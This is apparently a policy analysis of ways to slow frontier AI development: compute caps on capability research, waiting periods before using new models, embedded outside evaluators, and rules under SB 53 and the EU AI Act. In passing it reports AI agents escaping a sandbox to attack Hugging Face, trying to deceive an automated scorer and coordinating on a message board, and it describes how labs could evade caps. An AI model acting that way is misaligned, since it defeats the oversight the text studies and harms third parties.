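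A simpler argument supports the order of magnitude of the one-year estimate. Cutting research's share of compute from the 66% in the example disclosure to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If total compute doubles every six months, growth makes up that factor in about 12.8 months (6 × log2 4.4). At that point the capped lab has as much research compute as an uncapped lab had at the start, plus whatever it learned in the meantime. It should then progress at least as fast as the uncapped lab did from the start, so the cap can't delay any milestone by more than about 13 months. If compute instead grows threefold a year, the limit is about 16 months. A constant cap can therefore delay progress by only a limited amount, however long it stays in force.

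*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, models the pace of research as proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so a lab that halves its research compute still works at about 71% of its former speed. A lab that would need 18 months to go from fully automated coding to AI better than top experts takes 22.1 months if it halves the share of its compute used for research. Putting the larger cut, from 66% to 15%, into the same equations gives a delay of about nine months.

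These figures depend on how much research needs compute, and researchers disagree about that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds, in a simple theoretical model, that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Moving a fixed share of compute doesn't change the growth rate of compute after the initial cut, so in this model the time horizon would eventually grow as fast as before. The model assumes that ideas come from experiments that use compute, which rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable.

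Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, instead catalogued 36 actual innovations used in the main stage of training Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, which suggests that a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time. But Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation much. If he is right, a 15% cap would delay progress by less than a year.

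### How a lab could get around a cap

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give labs a strong reason to cheat. With extra auditing measures, they think an auditor could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, a lab that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than reported. By the same reasoning as before, that could shorten the delay by up to three months (6 × log2 1.4).

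Two of the loopholes that worry them most don't require an outright lie. A lab can put capability work in the wrong category or get it done on somebody else's chips. For example, it could pay another company to generate training data with its models and send back the best results. The August proposal would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. That would close part of the gap, but labs would also lose a useful source of data for ordinary improvements.

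Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the figures in documents that carry penalties for misreporting, first in the safety framework that California law requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to avoid signing a false statement. This seems plausible where the risk is honest mistakes or cheating by subordinates, but less so where the company has already decided to cheat.

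Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. A lab could test the early steps without committing to a cap, since logging, classifying and publishing don't slow anything down. A trial would show how much compute falls into the disputed categories. If two teams of reviewers classified the same month's logs and disagreed about 20% of the compute, they could not reliably tell whether the lab had stayed under a 15% cap.

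### Whether customers or research should give up compute

Gan asks how a regulator can get more safety research, to reduce the chance that humans lose control of AI, while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay in reaching each level of capability. The cap proposals mostly leave this question open. At full speed, the lab in Gan's model gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

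Taking the extra safety compute from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each capability arrives. But the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free once the lab has finished developing its most advanced model.

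The answer depends on how much customers lose from delay. If they would get more than 63.5% of all compute after the work is finished, delay hurts them enough that taking the safety compute from them alone does less harm overall. Below 63.5%, some should come from capability research as well. If every freed chip could serve customers, their share would rise to 95%, so the safety compute should come from them. If none could, perhaps because the lab built its data centres for training, their share would stay at 45%, so capability research should also contribute.

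In Gan's units, taking compute from customers reduces the danger by 0.084 for each unit of service they lose. Taking it from research reduces the danger by 0.062 if all the freed chips can serve customers, and by 0.111 if none can.

In Gan's main result, the lab moves compute from serving customers to safety. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The lab uses more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. The modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Letting the lab cut capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

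The two drops start from different levels of risk, but both cut the cumulative hazard, which is −ln(1 − probability), by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. Gan took the 75% starting risk from an example by the AI Futures Project and did not estimate it from data. Someone who thinks the starting risk is 2% could accept the model and conclude that the policy prevents about one percentage point of risk.

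Several assumptions carry the result:

- Safety research works well. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, adapting another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the main version, what researchers learn from weak models never becomes less useful for strong ones.
- Much of the learning is free. Half of safety learning at the normal rate needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to nearly 15%, about what the budget buys at a constant rate, speeds up learning by only 36%.
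- The danger ends when the lab reaches the final capability level, for instance because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. Gan also tested a version in which some danger continues, and it barely moved the 63.5% threshold.
- There is one lab, and the regulator can see and enforce how it uses its compute. A deadline of 12 months stands in for rivals.

The starting split also matters. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source even when customers could use every chip it frees. Gan thinks Anthropic is above that threshold, because its accounts show that at least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But not all of that spending is capability research, and if paying customers take 38%, the top of Gan's own range, only 62% is left for everything else. Dean and Larsen's example, with 66% for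 capability research, is just above the threshold. Gan's model therefore gives some support to their plan to cut capability research, but disclosure of a lab's actual split could reverse that conclusion.

### Waiting before using a new model

A waiting period restricts which models researchers may use without changing the amount of research compute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes one among five principles for legislation, as a way to limit the speed of "the AI automation loop". A lab that has trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. During the wait, the lab could use older models for capability research.

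The trigger is the arrival of the new model, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. A law would therefore have to define "significantly more capable" and say when training ends, which isn't obvious when a lab keeps improving a model for months after its main training run. A lab could also try to avoid the trigger by making many small upgrades. The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids having to define "significantly more capable" by letting labs use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The labs would still have to agree on when training finished.

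Anthropic adopted a much shorter version on November 30, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately, according to Parekh (2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, links investor pressure to the gap between this 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

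A 14-day wait is short even for testing. OpenAI needed 25 days to get from an inconclusive first result on its Astra model's cyber abilities to a firm one, so a comparable investigation at Anthropic could easily take longer than 14 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for the investigation, and for fixes if the result was bad.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to test waiting periods of 60 and 14 days. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals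 would not.

A simplified calculation shows what the delay depends on. Suppose the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days the lab gets through only w/r days of the work it could have done with the new model, so:

delay per model = w × (1 − 1/r)

| Wait | New model makes research 1.1 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 5 days | 7 days |
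| 60 days | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 8 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The delay repeats with each new model, so the total can be longer than a single wait. If six models each make research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait for each would delay research by 120 days in total, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 28 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had compared the September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

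Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a small first step. To keep the promise, Anthropic has to track which agents are doing capability research and which model each one runs on. These records are useful because a longer wait would require them too.

### Choosing between a cap and a wait

The AI Futures Project's model allows a rough comparison, using estimates from the group itself and from Gould and Bostock. The estimates have slightly different end points and all depend on the group's view of how AI progress speeds up, so their relative sizes are more informative than the exact numbers.

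| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year | An intelligence explosion |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| One large training run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

A cap slows research immediately, whatever the models can do, whereas a waiting period slows it only to the extent that models contribute to it. This makes waiting periods easier to accept for people who don't expect AI to speed up research much, since they should expect the wait to slow research only a little.

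The two also slow progress at different stages. The AI Futures Project found that a constant cap adds the most time at fairly low capability levels, while a nine-month lag allows faster progress early and slows it later. The group prefers the extra time late, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models are better at helping with safety research. But a lab that can't stop rivals from stealing or copying its models may be better off staying longer at a level where there is less to steal.

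Waiting could also narrow the gap between what labs and the public can use. If a lab is allowed to sell a new model before using it for capability research, customers and officials could see what the model can do before the lab uses it to help build a successor. This benefit disappears if the lab also holds back the public release.

Lifland and Dean compare the two approaches in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a reply to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers restrictions on internal use. They find caps about as good or slightly better, but say they might well change their minds. Ideally, they would combine the two. Because they consider the comparison close, they would support whichever approach is much easier to get adopted, which seems sensible given how uncertain the estimates are.

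Both approaches still require compute disclosures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that someone checking a waiting period has to confirm that no hidden chips are running the restricted model, and that the lab isn't sending its research questions to the public version of its own model or to a rival's. A lab that waits 60 days to use its new model but rents a competitor's equally capable one hasn't slowed down much.

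Lifland also explains that postponing a training run does little by itself, because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and the lab applies them all when the run starts. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang". It can produce a sudden jump in capability, and other developers may steal the unused methods before the run starts.

Both a fixed share and a fixed number of days ignore how dangerous a particular model is. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a ceiling on risk, with outside assessors estimating the danger each company poses in the coming period. In its example, each of three companies may run a risk of roughly 1% a month of permanently losing control. The group calls that enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A risk ceiling rewards a lab for working more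 safely as well as for slowing down, but it depends on assessors who can estimate the risk and withstand pressure from the companies. A share of compute is a much cruder measure, but auditors can count it.

### Delays that labs have made

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training in 2026, though neither has announced a cap on capability research.

| Lab | What it delayed | For how long | Why |
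|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To improve and test safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until it had tested safeguards and gathered evidence from smaller runs | The same |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until October 1 | A research model had reached the internet |
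| Anthropic, November | The main training run, or pretraining, of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | To improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment |

The six weeks apply to Anthropic's pretraining, while its pause in general releases of new frontier models lasts until the company has improved its programs for detecting misuse.

OpenAI acted after its agents had caused trouble. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic acted without any incident or credible concern about one. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. A lab that waits for incidents learns from them, but someone else may already have been harmed, as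 Hugging Face was.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days is consistent with this, because a six-week delay can erase a large part of a company's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a given capability, particularly if competitors and the company's own researchers keep working.

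What a lab does during the delay may matter more than how long the delay lasts. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models for much of the search. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. If they stay in their new jobs, their absence should slow capability research for longer than six weeks, so the transfers could be the more important measure.

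All these figures come from the company. A compute disclosure covering November to January would show whether capability research shrank during the delay or the lab used the chips for other experiments until the big run could start.

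## Giving outsiders the access and authority to check

Most of what the public knows about labs' delays, repairs and incidents comes from the labs themselves. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab, could confirm or correct these accounts. In September 2026, Amodei called such evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They would report incidents, check that a lab follows its own safety practices, and assess both its training process and its finished models.

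### What a checker needs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its release could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they began much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how the company operates, including whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour, and outsiders cannot learn this by testing a finished model.

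Outside checkers need access to unreleased models, training records and monitoring logs. They also need to talk to staff, because they may not know which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, one team at OpenAI already knew about the agents' message board in May 2026. An outsider who talked to that team could have heard about it weeks before the company's incident responders understood why it mattered.

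Outside evaluators get little from access unless they have the time and skill to use it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses expertise and repeatable tests. Evaluators' income also must not depend on whether the lab likes their results. They need freedom to publish and a way to reach someone who can stop a training run, since a report that comes out months later can't prevent harm during the run.

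### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

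OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on November 16. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their main question as whether models try to subvert the means of aligning or controlling them or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
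- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares the two companies' terms.

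| What a checker needs | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Models and records | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models and records, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Staff | METR interviewed about fifteen employees for its study of Anthropic's pace | Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
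| Time | Continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Money | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information and possible delays |
| Route to a stop | No outside power to stop a run | No outside power to stop a run, but Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |

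In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, but the company's terms fall well short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

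The pilot is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. Under the pilot, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Evidence from both pilots can become outdated. If the length of task that models can manage grows tenfold a year, it more than doubles during Apollo's four months, so some of Apollo's evidence will describe models far behind OpenAI's newest. Any delay in publication will widen the gap. Continuing access, as at Anthropic, avoids much of this problem.

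### How restrictions on publishing work

The redaction rule in Anthropic's agreement can be "narrow" in purpose and still cover most of what a reader would want to see. In METR's study of the company's pace, published three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

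Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week (an invented example). If Apollo can't verify this from the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers won't learn about the monitor, but Apollo can tell them that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to confirm awkward facts, because a long list of refusals would look bad.

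The restriction on Transluce may matter most. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models. An internal model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so public reports will leave out the kind of model that outsiders have most reason to ask about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed safety concerns. That power is the closest thing in the pilot to a way to stop development, but delaying a release doesn't halt training, and much of the danger arises before release.

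### The other frontier labs

Google and Meta have given METR access before, on narrower terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, for taking part in a process with more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations. METR planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but a periodic review of several companies doesn't replace a permanent team inside each one.

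METR does not list Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that have piloted its risk assessments, though a lab could use other evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. These grades cover safety in general, so they are only indirect evidence about outside access.

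In September, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Both statements are much weaker than Altman's, which committed OpenAI to the same first step. If only the labs that already welcome scrutiny accept embedded evaluators, the public will learn least about the labs that do not welcome it.

### How evaluators differ from bank examiners

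Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Both work on site, but bank supervisors have stronger legal powers. US law lets federal examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and makes corruptly obstructing an examination a crime. Regulators can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Transluce can request more access during its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can only appeal to executives or the board committee, or publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

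Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three features of bank supervision that Anthropic's plan leaves out:

- The bank can't punish its supervisor by withholding pay. The money comes from the state or a compulsory levy.
- The supervisor has a ladder of responses, from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know what comes next.
- At the top of the ladder, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product, blocking a dividend or withdrawing the bank's licence.

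The proposal would give a team inside each lab similar powers through a contract. Labs would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no lab directly paid the people checking it. The supervisor could stop any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

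Bank supervision, like voluntary evaluation of AI labs, began without a law. Before the US had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its members when rumours spread, published the results, and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious penalty because the banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. But a lab that left a voluntary evaluation scheme would lose some of its reputation and could still train models.

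Supervisors with legal powers can still be too lenient. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who were too deferential to banks and a culture that discouraged them from speaking up. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocol for its assessors also covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules give examiners and assessors less reason to go easy on a possible future employer, but they do little about the friendliness that develops between people who share an office.

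AI evaluators also have no agreed standard to apply, whereas bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for such a standard, since there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Giving evaluators the power to stop a run would therefore also mean trusting their judgement about when to use it.

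### Who inside the lab can stop a run?

An outsider's warning achieves nothing if nobody inside the lab has clear authority to act on it. *Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, is mainly about who can actually stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already running, rather than just recommend a delay, which plenty of people can do. It also covers who outside the lab checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

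As a first step, a lab would publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power to order a stop, who can override them, and who must be told about an override. Before acting on any important decision, it would also record the evidence, the objections and the name of the person who decided. An outside supervisor would eventually read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The lab would publish its build and check times, along with which checks must be complete before the next step.

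The paper requires each of these answers to include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else could measure, and a stop that the lab has used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has done neither should say so. OpenAI's system for cutting off its models within 35 seconds could meet the last requirement if an outsider watched a drill. Anthropic's policy already partly answers the first question, because it names the roles responsible for accepting a risk assessment.

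The written record might have helped in July. When the alarm sounded on June 27, OpenAI's responders decided that the run did not need to stop. If they had been required to write down their evidence, somebody else would have had a chance to object, and one of the colleagues who had already seen the message board might have spoken up. A map naming the person with authority over the run would not by itself have changed the decision.

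Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that the first lab to publish would lose little, because publication reveals how the lab makes decisions but not how to build a better model. The lab also does not have to slow down while competitors continue. The authors concede that it would face some administrative costs and damage to its reputation. They hope it would also gain customers, since a hospital or bank could more easily defend buying from a lab that can show who checked its system. If customers never ask who checked it, the first lab does the extra work for no commercial return.

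The argument about competitors is convincing, but the practice could harm a lab more overall than the paper implies. A record that names the executive who overrode a warning would be valuable evidence in a lawsuit, and a company preparing to sell shares will consider that risk. The paper also notes that a governance map shows outsiders where to apply pressure. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in labs adopting the practice.

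### Does voluntary access make evaluators too polite?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

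Even an honest evaluator may soften a report to keep its access. As an invented example, suppose 10% of reviews find a serious problem and the evaluator plays down half of those problems. Of 100 reviews, 95 would then look clean, but 5 of those 95 (about 5.3%) would hide a serious problem. Readers still learn something from a clean report, because the chance of a problem was 10% before they saw it. If the evaluator plays down nine problems out of ten, the chance after a clean report is 9.1%, so readers learn almost nothing. They can't easily tell which kind of evaluator they have.

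METR has already contradicted Anthropic in public, over its staff survey and its early warning threshold, which is good evidence that METR will criticise a lab whose cooperation it needs. But the two agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a lab should stop a valuable run.

Cotra, who works at METR, has a better reply, which is that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as possible so that other scientists can form their own view and spot an evaluator who is too friendly. Competitors could also copy safety methods that work. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they would rely much less on its judgement. The weakness is that the lab controls the redactions, and if it removes the best evidence, readers again have to trust the evaluator.

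Publicity also gives evaluators some protection. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, the company would be publicly breaking a prominent promise. Letting a six-week pilot lapse would attract much less attention, so evaluators are better protected by long, fixed terms than by short ones. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would mean labs could no longer choose whether to have them.

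Labs have a sound reason for some restrictions, because every organisation with sensitive access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. These incidents are a good reason to make evaluators work on the lab's premises and equipment, but a much weaker reason to limit which employees they can talk to there.

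### A checklist for any such arrangement

1. Can the evaluator examine the lab's most capable internal model and the records of its training, and publish findings about it?
2. Can any employee speak to the evaluator in private, without the lab's approval?
3. Does access last as long as the lab keeps training new models? If it ends sooner, who decides whether to renew it?
4. Who pays the evaluator, who chooses its staff, and who can dismiss them?
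5. What may the lab redact, who settles disputes about redactions, and how much of the key evidence was left in the last report?
6. Does the evaluator disclose every request for access that the lab refused?
7. Which named person can stop a run after a warning, how quickly must that person answer, and when did the lab last test the stop in front of an outsider?
8. Has the evaluator ever published something the lab clearly didn't want to hear, and did it keep its access afterwards?

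## Writing the duties into law and agreements

Voluntary access lasts only as long as the lab wants it to. A law can bind every lab, including those that would rather not give access, but it has to specify what triggers each duty. If the trigger is a public release, the duty begins after the lab has used the model internally, perhaps for months.

### What triggers a duty

Lawmakers have used or proposed five main triggers.

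| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, 10^26 in California's SB 53 | Gains from better methods, or from using more compute when the model runs |
| Total compute | Data centres able to perform 10^20 operations a second, in a US order since revoked | A lab that spreads its work over several smaller sites |
| Measured capability | "High-impact capabilities" in the AI Act | Abilities that the tests don't cover or that a lab is slow to test |
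| Company size | Annual revenue above $500 million for SB 53's stricter duties | A well-funded start-up with no sales |
| Internal use | The start of internal deployment, in Dario Amodei's November outline | Use that a lab describes as mere testing |

Training compute has been the most popular measure for setting thresholds because a lab has to plan it in advance and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. The earlier illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% efficiency, would pass the EU's threshold in under three days and California's in about 29.

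In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that this trigger was already going out of date. Regulators could once roughly predict a model's capability from the compute and data used in its main training run. Reasoning models weakened that link because they improve when they compute for longer before answering, which adds nothing to the training total. Two labs could train identical models just below a threshold, and the one that let its model reason for longer would have the more capable system. Caputo also expected more companies to reach the frontier this way, which would mean regulators could no longer watch only a few famous ones.

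Adding inference compute to the total would not solve the problem. If a lab's agents used a million chip-hours on one project, at the same chip speed and efficiency as above, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or 1.4% of California's threshold. The project would add little to a combined total of training and inference compute, whatever the agents did.

Caputo's argument relied partly on reports from late 2024 that larger training runs were disappointing. That part looks weaker now because labs have kept planning larger runs. The rest has held up better, since METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. The frontier labs are also probably all well above 10^26 operations. A compute threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to decide which companies a law covers, but a poor way to decide when a company has to do something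 new. A law could instead tie new duties to an event inside the lab, such as the day most staff can first use a model, which Anthropic already records.

Revenue is easy to audit but is a poor measure of danger. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft from June 2026 covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the laws of California and New York use revenue only to identify "large" developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill that grew out of the draft, which sorted companies into three tiers by compute, revenue and spending on AI. Counting spending allows the bill to cover start-ups that have no sales.

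### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. No official has to approve either document. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the senator's office, emphasises these disclosures, along with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

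SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

The law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But it defines these incidents narrowly, as deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Its agents did try to deceive an automated scorer, but the law covers deception only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that this did not. FPF notes that the June federal draft did not require actual harm but left out deception, so combining the two definitions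 would cover more near misses than either does alone.

Nobody can use SB 53 to stop a training run or a release. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The prospect of explaining a false statement in court probably deters a large lab more than the fine does.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations, even if training has not finished. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. As in California, the law does not require official approval before release.

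The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with $30 billion in turnover could be fined up to $900 million. Losing the European market would also hurt a lab, but the Commission has no power to stop a training run in California.

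The Next Web points out a more basic limit: the duties apply when a company places a model on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such model testing beyond the law's reach.

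The text partly supports both sides. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to describe a cyber evaluation. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real companies' servers. The labs can reply that this phrase means a deliberate field trial, whereas they meant to keep their agents in a sandbox. If that argument succeeds, a lab that accidentally lets a test escape has fewer duties than one that plans a careful real-world trial.

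The Commission has a stronger case over the roughly 5% of attacking agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. The timing may still help OpenAI, since the attack took place about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine.

Labs also use models internally without testing them. Under a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes much of the code for a lab's next product might well be essential to that product. A ruling on this point could matter more for recursive self-improvement than the outcome of the Hugging Face dispute.

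### The White House accord

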